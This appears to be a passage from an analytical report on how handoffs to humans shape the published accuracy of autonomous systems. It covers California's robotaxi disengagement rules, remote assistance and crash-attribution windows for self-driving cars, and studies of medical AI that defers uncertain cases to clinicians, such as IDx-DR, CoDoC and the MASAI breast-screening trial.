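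The statement describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", which is hard to reconcile with the legal definition. Under that definition, a test driver who switched off the software at the end of a shift had nothing to report, because nothing had failed and safety did not require the driver to take over. The department's own February press release was closer to the law, since it described disengagements as takeovers due to a technology failure or other concern.

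If companies were reporting routine switch-offs anyway, the department could have told them to stop or asked for a reason code with each entry. If they weren't, the rule did not have the fault the department described. Precautionary takeovers are a better argument for the department's position, because the definition was vague about them. But that vagueness was at least as good a reason to clarify the definition as to repeal the rule.

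### What the new measures miss

Suppose a test car, with its sensors and software running normally, turns left across traffic and misjudges the speed of an oncoming truck. The test driver brakes in time to avoid a crash. Under the old definition, this counted as a disengagement because safe operation required the driver to take over.

Under the new rules, the takeover is reportable only if it counts as a response to a system failure. There was no crash, and the immobilization category covers only cars operating without a driver. The hard-braking category doesn't apply either, because the driver braked, not the software.

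The California DMV testing rules define a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the software from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis". A company could argue that its software had not malfunctioned, because it had done what its developers built it to do and could have driven on normally after the turn.

A regulator could argue that nearly hitting a truck counts as degraded driving, since the definition includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". The form also lists weather, construction and the actions of other road users as possible causes, so the department apparently expects reports of more than broken parts. But "degraded" usually means worse than normal, and software that always misjudges trucks is not doing worse than normal when it misjudges this one. The California DMV statement also says that companies must report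 a takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure.

The adopted text does not clearly require a report when a driver takes over because the car is driving badly but has not malfunctioned. The narrower reading, which requires no report in these cases, seems more natural, and a company could reasonably defend it. But these takeovers would reveal the most about how well the software makes driving decisions.

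Takeovers at the edge of a car's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in, probably also go unreported. The rules list leaving that domain and a system failure as separate reasons for a person to take over, but the monthly report covers only system failures. If fog makes conditions unsuitable for the car and the driver takes the wheel, the company may not have to report it.

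The new rules require companies to report system failures regardless of what their simulations predict would have happened without a human takeover. Otherwise, a company could replay the recorded scene without the takeover and leave the event out if the simulation showed no crash. Such replays could still usefully supplement the count, because they would separate takeovers that prevented a crash from those that were merely cautious, but the rules do not require companies to run or publish them. The department may ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before a system failure, which would help an outside expert check a replay.

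The definition of an immobilization also has a gap. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The California State Assembly paper uses the blackout as an example of immobilization but also states that the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot.

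A stop meets the definition only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. If the car starts moving again on its own, or after advice from remote staff who don't drive it themselves, the stop doesn't count, however long it blocked the lane. Many of those 1,593 stops would therefore probably not have been reportable under the new rules.

The rules are inconsistent on this point. A company reporting a stopped car can select a command from a remote assistant as the way the car was cleared, but the same rules forbid remote assistants to drive. One company might reasonably report cars freed this way while another leaves them out, so their counts would again measure different things.

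### Was the change an improvement?

The new rules are clearly an improvement for driverless cars in commercial service. These cars had been exempt from disengagement reports, and their operators must now report miles, crashes and at least the worst stops. Ending disengagement reports also gives companies less reason to discourage cautious takeovers during testing. A test driver who brakes early near a cyclist no longer adds to a number that journalists will use against the company.

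The case for dropping the reports is weaker for supervised testing. When a car has a test driver, its crash record depends on both the software and the driver. A car whose software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles can have no crashes if the driver catches every mistake. Disengagement reports were a crude measure of the driver's contribution, but they were the main one available to the public. System-failure reports will replace only part of that information.

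The change also breaks a data series that had run for more than a decade. Comparing companies was never sound, but comparing one company's reports over time was more reasonable if it tested on similar roads and interpreted the definition the same way. A company's system failures in 2027 will not be comparable with its disengagements in 2025.

Companies also still have a reason to classify a doubtful takeover as something other than a malfunction. To test without a driver, a company must first complete 50,000 miles with one (500,000 for heavy trucks) and submit its system failures from the previous year. The department has broad powers to request information about incidents, but it can't easily ask about a takeover it doesn't know about.

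California could have treated takeovers as it now treats hard braking, with the car recording every one automatically and the company adding a reason. End-of-shift switch-offs would be easy to filter out of such a log. The doubtful cases would remain, with the sensor data attached, so someone outside the company could judge whether the driver had needed to step in.

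## How much do driverless cars rely on remote staff, and who is charged with a failure after a handoff?

A driverless car has no test driver to take the wheel when it encounters something confusing, so it sends a request for advice to staff in an office. California's disengagement reports did not count these requests, and none of the seven companies that a US senator questioned in 2026 would say how often they happen. Waymo's published staffing figures limit how much help its cars could have received, but that limit is high enough to allow a short request every mile. When something goes wrong after a handoff, whether the AI's record shows an error depends largely on the counting rule.

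### How remote assistance works

Aurora's remote assistance staff can help its driverless trucks with an unusual road closure, but a truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so, as Interiano explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

Waymo's letter to the same senator describes a session in more detail:

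1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software passes the request to a free agent with the right certification. The car stays in charge meanwhile and usually settles the question before anyone replies.
3. If the question is still open, the agent answers it or suggests a path. The average time from request to reply is "a matter of seconds".
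4. The car checks the advice against current conditions and then follows, delays or rejects it. The agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from any car in the fleet.

Some requests to remote staff are only about whether the car is empty or clean, while others are for a way around an obstacle. Motional's cars stop and send a description of the scene with a proposed plan. A remote worker can approve the plan or replace it, for example with two lane changes to get past a blocked pickup area.

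In remote driving, by contrast, a person does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating from a distance. Tesla was the only company in the seven letters to say its staff may do this. As a last resort, they can take control once a car has slowed to 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph, usually to get it out of an awkward spot. Waymo comes close with a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle, though as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

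The difference between steering a car remotely and advising it matters partly because of delay. Waymo's signals typically take 150 milliseconds one way between a car and its US staff, and 250 milliseconds for its staff in the Philippines. A car at 30 mph travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, which could be a serious problem for someone steering it. For someone giving advice, the time spent reading the scene matters much more, because the same car travels 220 feet in five seconds. Remote assistance therefore can't help avoid an imminent crash, and Waymo says it isn't meant for that.

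### What the companies told Senator Markey

On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often remote sessions occur, per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them change the car's driving plan. All seven declined to give a frequency, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office. The report argues that frequent sessions would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy and that the public should know how often they occur.

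The companies gave several reasons for not disclosing their rates. May Mobility wrote that its rate changes constantly as the technology improves, and that without a standard definition such figures "aren't comparable and could be misleading". Waymo called the data a trade secret that would show competitors its engineering progress. Nuro cited security and privacy as well as commercial secrecy, and Tesla cited trade secrets. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. Motional and Zoox explained their procedures without giving a rate. Most of the letters also stressed that the automated system stays in control throughout a session, so it doesn't lose autonomy as it would in a takeover.

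May Mobility is right that different companies' figures are hard to compare. In California, two companies' disengagement counts can differ widely when each interprets the definition its own way. That is a reason to agree on a definition, but it has little bearing on whether one company could publish the trend in its own figures.

Waymo said that improvements to its software had "materially reduced" requests per mile, but it gave no figures or dates, and no one outside the company can check the claim. A fall could reflect better software, but it could also come from easier roads or a higher threshold for asking for help. Deciding when to ask is part of driving safely, as the safety researcher Koopman argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*. Koopman's example of a car responding badly to a situation it couldn't handle is the Cruise robotaxi that hit a pedestrian in 2023 and then dragged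 her along the road. A car that stays put and asks for help in such a situation is safer, even though it makes more requests per mile.

Waymo also claimed that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. This is a good objection to counting raw requests, because a car that requests help as a precaution and then solves the problem itself has not handed it off. However, Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the plan, which would exclude those precautionary requests, and Waymo withheld that figure too. The requests that reach an agent are probably harder than average, since the car has had several seconds to resolve the easy ones.

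The one number Motional did publish is the share of its remote interactions that involved unusual static obstacles, which fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by March 2026. In its letter, Motional attributes the drop to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. That is plausible, but the share doesn't show whether the cars need less help overall. Suppose Motional had 100 sessions over a given distance in 2022, 90 about static obstacles and 10 about other things. The total over the same distance would now be about 11 if the other 10 had stayed constant, but 1,500 if the 90 had.

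Markey also asked about every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential. Aurora replied that its staff do not operate the trucks. Zoox pointed to its federal crash reports, which would mention any role remote staff had played.

### What Waymo's staffing allows

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) offers a way to bound the answer. As of February 17, 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time. Waymo's 3,000 cars drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. So:

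- 70 agents × 168 hours × 3,600 seconds = 42.3 million agent-seconds a week
- 42.3 million ÷ 4 million miles = 10.6 seconds per mile
- 42.3 million ÷ 400,000 rides = 106 seconds per ride

If each agent deals with one car at a time, these figures are upper limits on the time Waymo's agents spent on an average mile or ride. The real figures must be lower, perhaps much lower, because the total includes time spent waiting for requests. It also includes the work of the Event Response Team, senior agents who deal with collisions, police and towing.

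The bound does rule out office staff secretly driving the cars most of the time. If the cars averaged 15 mph (an assumption, since Waymo doesn't give the speed), a mile took 240 seconds, and staff could have attended to a car for at most 4.4% of its driving time.

This average is much weaker evidence of how often the cars requested help. If a request takes an agent 10 seconds, 70 agents could handle about one per mile. If it takes 30 seconds, they could handle one every 2.8 miles. The true rate could also be a hundredth of that, with agents idle for most of their shifts. The average doesn't show what happens when many cars need help at once, as in the San Francisco blackout in December 2025, and it excludes people with other job titles, such as the field crews who retrieve stranded cars.

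Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its robotaxi service, was more open in 2023. After a New York Times story about its support staff, chief executive Kyle Vogt wrote that its cars were in a remote assistance session 2–4% of the time, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. He thought this rate was already so low that reducing it further would save little money. The company added that a session typically occurred every four to five miles and that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Like Waymo, it said its cars often opened a session before it was certain they needed help.

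At 15 mph, Cruise's 2–4% is 4.8 to 9.6 seconds of assistance per mile. Waymo's staff in February 2026 could have supplied at most 10.6 seconds per mile, so they could just about have helped at Cruise's 2023 rate. They would have been busy between 45% and 91% of the time. The upper end seems unrealistic, because cars would often have had to wait for help, but the lower end would have been manageable. Waymo's cars may well need far less help than Cruise's did, but the staffing figures aren't enough to prove it.

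Cruise's disclosure also shows that a single measure of handoffs can mislead. For 2019, the company reported about one disengagement every 12,000 miles. In 2023, its cars opened remote sessions at least 2,400 times as often. The figures come from different years and kinds of driving, and a remote session is much milder than a disengagement. Still, anyone who saw only the disengagement rate would have greatly underestimated how often the cars connected to remote staff.

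Waymo's staffing figures are already dated. In September 2026 it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone and drove nearly half of its miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Without a newer count of remote staff, nobody can tell whether the ceiling has risen or fallen.

### Crashes just after a handoff

Crashes during remote assistance still count on a driverless car's record, because the automated system stays on. The crash rate for Waymo's driverless service therefore covers the software and the remote staff together. That is the right measure for a passenger or a pedestrian, but it does not show how safely the software would drive without the staff.

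Crashes are harder to attribute when the automated mode switches off before impact. Counting only crashes that happen while the software is running would give a perfect record to a system that shut down one second before every collision. Regulators and companies therefore also count crashes that happen within a set time after the switch-off.

The U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report a crash if the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. Even a failed attempt to switch the system on during that period counts. For Level 3 to 5 systems, the order covers crashes that cause injuries and many that only damage property. For Level 2 driver assistance, it covers only more serious crashes, such as those that trigger an airbag or put someone in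 the hospital.

In its safety reports on FSD (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that a person must watch constantly, Tesla counts a collision if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it. The rule covers cases where the driver switches the system off or it "aborts on its own shortly before impact", in Tesla's words as quoted in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. According to Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Tesla says the window allows for the time drivers need to recognize a hazard and take control.

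Suppose the software lets the car drift into the wrong lane, and the driver takes over, tries to steer back, and hits a barrier 12 seconds later. This crash would count under the federal 30-second window but not under Tesla's shorter one. However, a car at 60 mph covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so the federal rule will also count some crashes that the driver alone caused.

That flaw matters less for the federal order, which is meant to find possible defects, because reporting a crash doesn't assign blame. The order doesn't collect mileage either, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* cautions that its counts are not adjusted for how far each company drives. Tesla does publish a crash rate, so its choice of window directly affects the result. A 30-second window could only raise Tesla's crash count, and the increase would depend on how many collisions happen between 5 and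 30 seconds after a switch-off.

Remote driving could create a gap even in the federal rule. If the automated system counts as off while a Tesla employee drives the car remotely, a crash 40 seconds into the session might not be reportable. Such a crash would probably be minor because the car would be going no more than 10 mph.

A window of any length leaves out the crashes that the driver prevented. Tesla's rate therefore measures the software and the driver supervising it together, as with California's supervised test cars.

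### Two failures, charged three ways

In 2021, a Pony.ai car crashed within 2.5 seconds of its automated system shutting down, which shows why failures need to be counted for a window of time after a handoff. According to the California State Assembly paper, the system shut itself down because a diagnostic check had misread a harmless rounding difference as a mismatch in the car's location. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled three vehicles. California later let the company test again only with a safety driver, which suggests that nobody had been at the wheel.

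At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car then sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car did not crash, and its automated driving system did not switch off.

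| Case | Charged to the AI | Charged to the person | Charged to both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pony.ai, 2021 | One crash, caused by a needless shutdown | No AI error. A driver, if there was one, failed to react within 2.5 seconds. If there wasn't, the crash is on nobody's record | One crash |
| Waymo and the school bus, 2026 | One illegal pass, because the car acted on a wrong answer | No AI error, since the car stopped and asked. The agent gave one wrong answer | One illegal pass |

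Pony.ai's crash is clearly attributable to the AI, because the software created the emergency and even an alert driver would have had very little time to respond. The crash would count under both the federal window and Tesla's.

Responsibility for the school bus incident is less clear. The remote agent was wrong, but Waymo and the other companies had assured Markey that their cars can refuse unsafe advice. Markey's office says in its report that the incident casts doubt on this. The companies' letters mostly describe a check for physical danger, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. That check may well work, but the Austin car had sent the agent a factual question that it couldn't reliably answer itself, so it had no reliable way to detect a wrong answer.

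The Markey report also raises the questions of whether the agent had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection contributed to the incident. The agent was in Michigan, so the incident is not evidence against Waymo's overseas staff. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

How Waymo assigns the error affects what it fixes. Its letter says that agents who make mistakes lose their certification at once and must retrain. That is a sensible response to a careless answer, but it would do little about a badly worded prompt, an unclear camera view or software that gives a single reply too much weight. Waymo's cars had also had trouble with school buses before the January incident. The company recalled them in December 2025 after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, as The Star reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed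 stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

With more cases, the choice of whom to charge would change the published rates. In a hypothetical fleet that meets 1,000 stopped school buses, the cars handle 950 on their own and pass 5 of those illegally. They ask staff for advice about the other 50 and pass 3 illegally after wrong answers. If every illegal pass counts against the AI, its error rate is 0.8%. If the wrong answers count against the staff, the AI's rate falls to 0.53% and the staff's rate is 6%. The combined rate is 0.8% either way, because a car drove past the bus in all 8 cases.

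These rates don't measure whether the advice helped, which depends on what the cars would have done without it. If they would have illegally passed 20 of those 50 buses, the staff prevented 17 illegal passes on balance, but if they would have waited at all 50, the staff caused 3. In Austin, the car had stopped correctly before it requested help, but the NTSB's account does not establish whether it would have stayed there if nobody had answered.

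## What happens to a medical AI's accuracy when it sets patients aside?

Doctors can often find out later whether a patient the AI set aside was ill, so some medical studies have enough data to include those patients in the calculation and see how much the AI's accuracy changes. With a self-driving car, nobody can be sure whether it would have crashed if a person had not stepped in.

These studies usually report accuracy as two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

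Patients can drop out of both figures in several ways. A photo may be too blurred for the AI to read. The AI may read it but be unsure, and refer the patient to a doctor. Or the researchers may have excluded the patient before the study began, perhaps because of earlier eye surgery.

### Unreadable photos in the IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR examines photos of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. In 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized to work without a clinician interpreting the image.

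For the trial behind that decision, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care practices, and 892 completed the procedures. Specialist graders, whose verdict on separate and better images served as the truth, could not provide a complete grading for 40 of them. IDx-DR rejected the photos of another 33. That left 819 people for the main analysis, but the graders had also assessed the 33 rejected patients:

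| IDx-DR's output | Disease | No disease | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Cleared | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| No result | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| Total | 208 | 644 | 852 |

The accuracy depends on what happens to the 33 people without a result.

| Treatment of unreadable patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left out | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Nobody follows them up | 83.2% | 89.9% |
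| All go to an eye doctor | 88.0% | 86.3% |

If nobody follows up with these patients, the 10 with disease count as missed, and sensitivity falls by about four points. If all of these patients see an eye doctor, sensitivity rises slightly, but 23 healthy people make an unnecessary visit and specificity falls by about three points.

These changes are modest, but the lower sensitivity, 83.2%, would have been awkward for the company. Abràmoff and colleagues compare their published sensitivity, 87.2% after a statistical adjustment, with a target of 85%. A sensitivity of 83.2% would have missed that target but still passed the trial's formal test, which only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%.

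The trial's worst-case calculation covered only the 40 people without a complete expert grading. If all those gradings had contradicted the AI, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which implies about 16 more missed patients. Adding the 10 with unreadable photos would lower sensitivity to roughly 77%. That estimate is very pessimistic, but it shows how much 73 missing people can matter when only about 200 have the disease.

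Of those 73 people, 48% had a clouded lens or one that the graders couldn't assess, compared with 10% of the people in the main analysis, and 48% were 65 or older, compared with 31%. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about older patients with cataracts than about other patients.

Coverage also depended on how persistent the staff were. They could try three times, widen the patient's pupils with eye drops, then try three more times. About 35% of patients needed at least one retry and 24% needed the drops. A clinic without time for this would get many more unreadable results from the same software.

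The effect of excluding patients in advance is harder to assess. The trial kept out people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, people previously diagnosed with severe retinopathy, and people who had had retinal surgery or laser treatment. This made sense for a product meant to screen people without known eye disease. The exclusions may even have lowered the measured sensitivity, because IDx-DR found every case above a certain severity and the excluded patients probably included many severe cases.

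*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, describes a test of IDx-DR 2.0, later than the 2018 trial, on patients in a Dutch diabetes care system. The software's sensitivity was 91% when specialists graded the images by one set of criteria and 68% when they used another. That 23-point gap is several times larger than any the unreadable photos could have caused in the 2018 trial. Two published sensitivities for IDx-DR are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same grading criteria and counted patients with unreadable photos the same way.

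### What rejection cost patients in Thailand

In Google's 2020 field study in Thailand, led by Emma Beede, nurses at 11 clinics photographed the eyes of people with diabetes and ran the images through Google's retinopathy AI. In the first six months, the AI rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. IDx-DR had rejected 3.9% of patients in its trial, but that figure counts people after repeated attempts, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Few of the Thai clinics had a room they could darken properly for eye photography.

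Patients whose photos the AI rejected had to see a specialist at another site on another day, which could mean a long trip and time off work. This frustrated nurses when they could see that a slightly blurred photo showed a healthy eye. Some nurses spent time retaking photos that the AI then rejected again.

Accuracy on readable images doesn't reflect any of these problems. Counting rejected patients as correctly referred also assumes that they see an eye doctor. In the IDx-DR trial, 10 patients with disease had unreadable photos. If only half of them had seen an eye doctor, sensitivity would have been 85.6% instead of 88.0%.

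Under STARD 2015, the main reporting checklist for diagnostic studies, researchers should explain how they handled indeterminate results and missing data, and include a diagram of how participants moved through the study. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension for AI systems, adds items on the datasets, the AI itself and fairness. Neither checklist prescribes how to count an unreadable scan, so researchers can follow both and still lead with the accuracy on the cases the AI kept. A table with a "no result" row, like the first one above, is the most useful thing they can publish, because each clinic can then apply its own follow-up rate.

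### Deferring on purpose

Some developers deliberately design their systems to set aside patients whose cases are uncertain. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts orthopedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. It accepts an answer only if the model is confident, the symptoms in the note support the answer, and a check on the note's language finds no problem. Otherwise, it defers to a clinician.

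The system kept 72.3% of 5,000 notes and deferred the rest. It was right on 84.4% of the notes it kept, an error rate of 15.6%. When it had to answer every note, it was right on 71.5%, an error rate of 28.5%. These figures imply that it would have been right on only about 38% of the notes it deferred.

The combined accuracy of the AI and clinicians is unknown because the test did not include clinicians reading the deferred notes. If clinicians were right on 90% of those notes, the combined accuracy would be 86%. If they were right on 60%, it would be 78%, below the 84.4% for the cases the AI kept.

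Two systems with the same score can also leave humans with very different amounts of work. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, compared two methods for deciding which patients an AI should defer when it checks chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs. Both reached an F1 score of 0.96, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, but one deferred 36% of patients and the other 69%.

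#### Decision referral in breast screening

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a design they call decision referral on exams from the German screening program. The AI scores each exam from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks. It reports exams below a lower threshold as normal and warns of possible cancer in exams above an upper threshold. A radiologist decides the exams in between without seeing the AI's assessment.

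At two screening sites whose data the developers had not used for training, the results were:

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI, with referral to a radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI alone was worse than a radiologist on both measures, but the two together were better than either alone. As in the worked example with 1,000 cases, the AI only has to do better than people on the cases it keeps for the combination to come out ahead. The AI correctly cleared 63.0% of normal exams without a radiologist.

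Leibig and colleagues lead with the combined result, which is the right one for judging the design. They also report the probability that the AI scores an exam with cancer higher than a normal one, which was 0.982 on the exams it kept and 0.951 on all exams. Quoting only the 0.982 would wrongly suggest that the AI was better than radiologists at the whole job.

The ordinary error rate on kept cases would be almost meaningless here because breast cancer is rare in screening. The developers set the lower threshold so that about 3% of cancers in their validation data fell below it. Suppose 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer and the AI clears about 630 of those 1,000 exams. It would then miss a cancer in about one of every 3,500 exams it cleared, an error rate of 0.03%. But even clearing exams at random would give an error rate of only 0.6%. Sensitivity avoids this problem because it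 is calculated only from the women who have cancer.

The results also depend on the choice of thresholds. With one pair, the AI cleared 73.8% of normal exams, and the combination had a specificity of 95.9% but a sensitivity of 86.8%, slightly below the radiologist's. With another pair, the AI cleared 44.5% of normal exams, and the combination had a sensitivity of 91.8% but gave more false alarms than the radiologist.

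This evidence has two serious limits. First, the simulation pairs the AI's answers with decisions radiologists had already made, which assumes they would decide the same way if they received only the uncertain exams. Second, the data include only cancers that screening found, not those that both of the program's radiologists missed, so a sensitivity of 89.8% means 89.8% of the cancers those two found between them. The comparison is also with a single radiologist, whereas the German program has two read each exam and holds a conference on the doubtful ones.

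#### CoDoC

A low confidence score isn't a good reason to defer if the clinician is likely to do even worse. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a small program developed mainly at Google and DeepMind that sits on top of an existing diagnostic AI. CoDoC uses past cases with known outcomes to estimate whether the AI or the clinicians are right more often at each level of the AI's score. It then defers only at the scores where the clinicians do better.

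The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months. This standard is tougher than the one in the German data because it includes cancers found after the screening. Two readers, with a third to settle disagreements, had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. The AI alone had 64.9% and 93.9%. With CoDoC choosing between the AI and the readers, the figures were 68.3% and 96.9%.

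The number of human readings per exam fell from 2.1 to 0.7, so the AI kept roughly two thirds of the exams. The false-positive rate among healthy women fell by 0.8 points, from 3.9% to 3.1%. Dividing that drop by two thirds, a rough estimate based on the earlier formula for combined error, suggests that the AI's false-positive rate on the exams it kept was about 1.2 points below that of the human readers.

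Google DeepMind (2023) announced a 25% reduction in false positives. The figure covers both the cases the AI decided and those it handed to humans, so handoffs do not distort it. But the false positive rate fell from 3.9% to 3.1%, which is closer to a 21% reduction, or about eight fewer false alarms per 1,000 healthy women.

In a US dataset, CoDoC found the same share of cancers as the radiologists and cut the false-positive rate from 15.5% to 9.1% with about half the readings. However, the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered CoDoC's sensitivity by about three percentage points.

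CoDoC did not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested it with five commercial AI systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from almost 24,000 people in Dhaka, and it improved specificity for three of them. For the two strongest systems, even a deferral rule with the unfair advantage of being fitted to the test data could add almost nothing, because the radiologists were rarely better than these systems at any confidence level.

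#### Reporting only the normal X-rays

Some systems keep only the cases they classify as normal with high confidence. In a Danish study from 2023, Plesner and colleagues applied a commercial AI of this kind to chest X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. It passed 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays to a radiologist, which gave it a sensitivity of 99.1%. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones and passed the rest to the radiologist too.

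The AI therefore kept 130 X-rays, 8.5% of the total. Ten of those were abnormal, so its error rate on the cases it kept was 7.7%. Both this figure and the 99.1% are correct, though 7.7% sounds alarming by comparison. Only one of the 10 missed X-rays had a critical abnormality.

Much of the 7.7% comes from the mix of patients, 72% of whom had an abnormal X-ray. If only 10% had been abnormal, as might be the case in a healthier population, the same AI would have cleared about 252 normal X-rays and one abnormal one for every 1,000 patients, an error rate of about 0.4% on the cases it kept. A hospital therefore can't rely on an error rate measured at another hospital with different patients.

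The three designs lead with different kinds of figures:

| Design | Share the AI keeps | Result on kept cases | Combined result | Headline figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision referral, Germany | At least 63% of normal exams | 0.982 ranking score | 89.8% sensitivity, 94.3% specificity | Combined |
| CoDoC with two UK readers | About two thirds of exams | False-positive rate about 1.2 points below the readers' | 68.3% sensitivity, 96.9% specificity | Combined |
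| Normal chest X-rays, Denmark | 8.5% of X-rays | 7.7% wrong | At most 99.1% sensitivity, since radiologists can also miss abnormalities | The AI's sensitivity over all X-rays |

### Why the MASAI trial avoids the problem

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, avoided these difficulties by comparing groups of women instead of sets of exams. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. The analysis left out only 19 of them.

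The AI scored each exam from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. This reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

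The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find but that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| Outcome | With AI support | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Handoffs can't distort this comparison. The trial randomly assigned women to groups before the AI saw any exams, so both groups should contain about the same mix of easy and hard cases. If a cancer goes undetected and later causes symptoms, it counts against the woman's group whether the AI gave it a low score or a radiologist overlooked it. Sending more exams to two readers improves the AI group's result only if those readers find more cancers. The trial therefore compares the combined error of the AI and radiologists with the error of people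 working without the AI.

The interval cancer result is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the AI reduced interval cancers. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, with a confidence interval that ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. The position paper gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4. But the AI group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive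 and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That seems reasonable, but longer follow-up would give better evidence.

MASAI also doesn't show how well the AI would do alone, because a radiologist read every exam. The AI's score determined which exams a second radiologist also read, and that score depends on the software version. In *Performance across different versions*, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, while a newer one gave it to 93.5%. Both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. A hospital that installs the newer version will therefore send a different set of exams to two readers than the trial did.

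Studies without random assignment have found similar gains, with 17% to 18% more cancers detected, according to the position paper. These studies are weaker evidence because the women screened with AI may have had a different cancer rate from those screened without it.

### Systems that decide alone and escalate

Doctronic's prescription-renewal AI in Utah is meant to go further than MASAI's and eventually make decisions without a physician. Its published 91% agreement rate leaves out the requests it escalated. A figure for all requests can include those too, counting each as right if the physician thought it appropriate:

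- 0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69% = 85%

So physicians agreed with about 85% of what the AI did. This figure summarizes its judgment more fairly than 91%, but it gives an unnecessary appointment the same weight as an unsafe renewal. A patient would want to know the rate of each.

Patients whose requests the AI escalated got a telehealth appointment with a human, according to the state's data sheet, which Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes. That is a much smaller burden than the trip to another clinic in Thailand.

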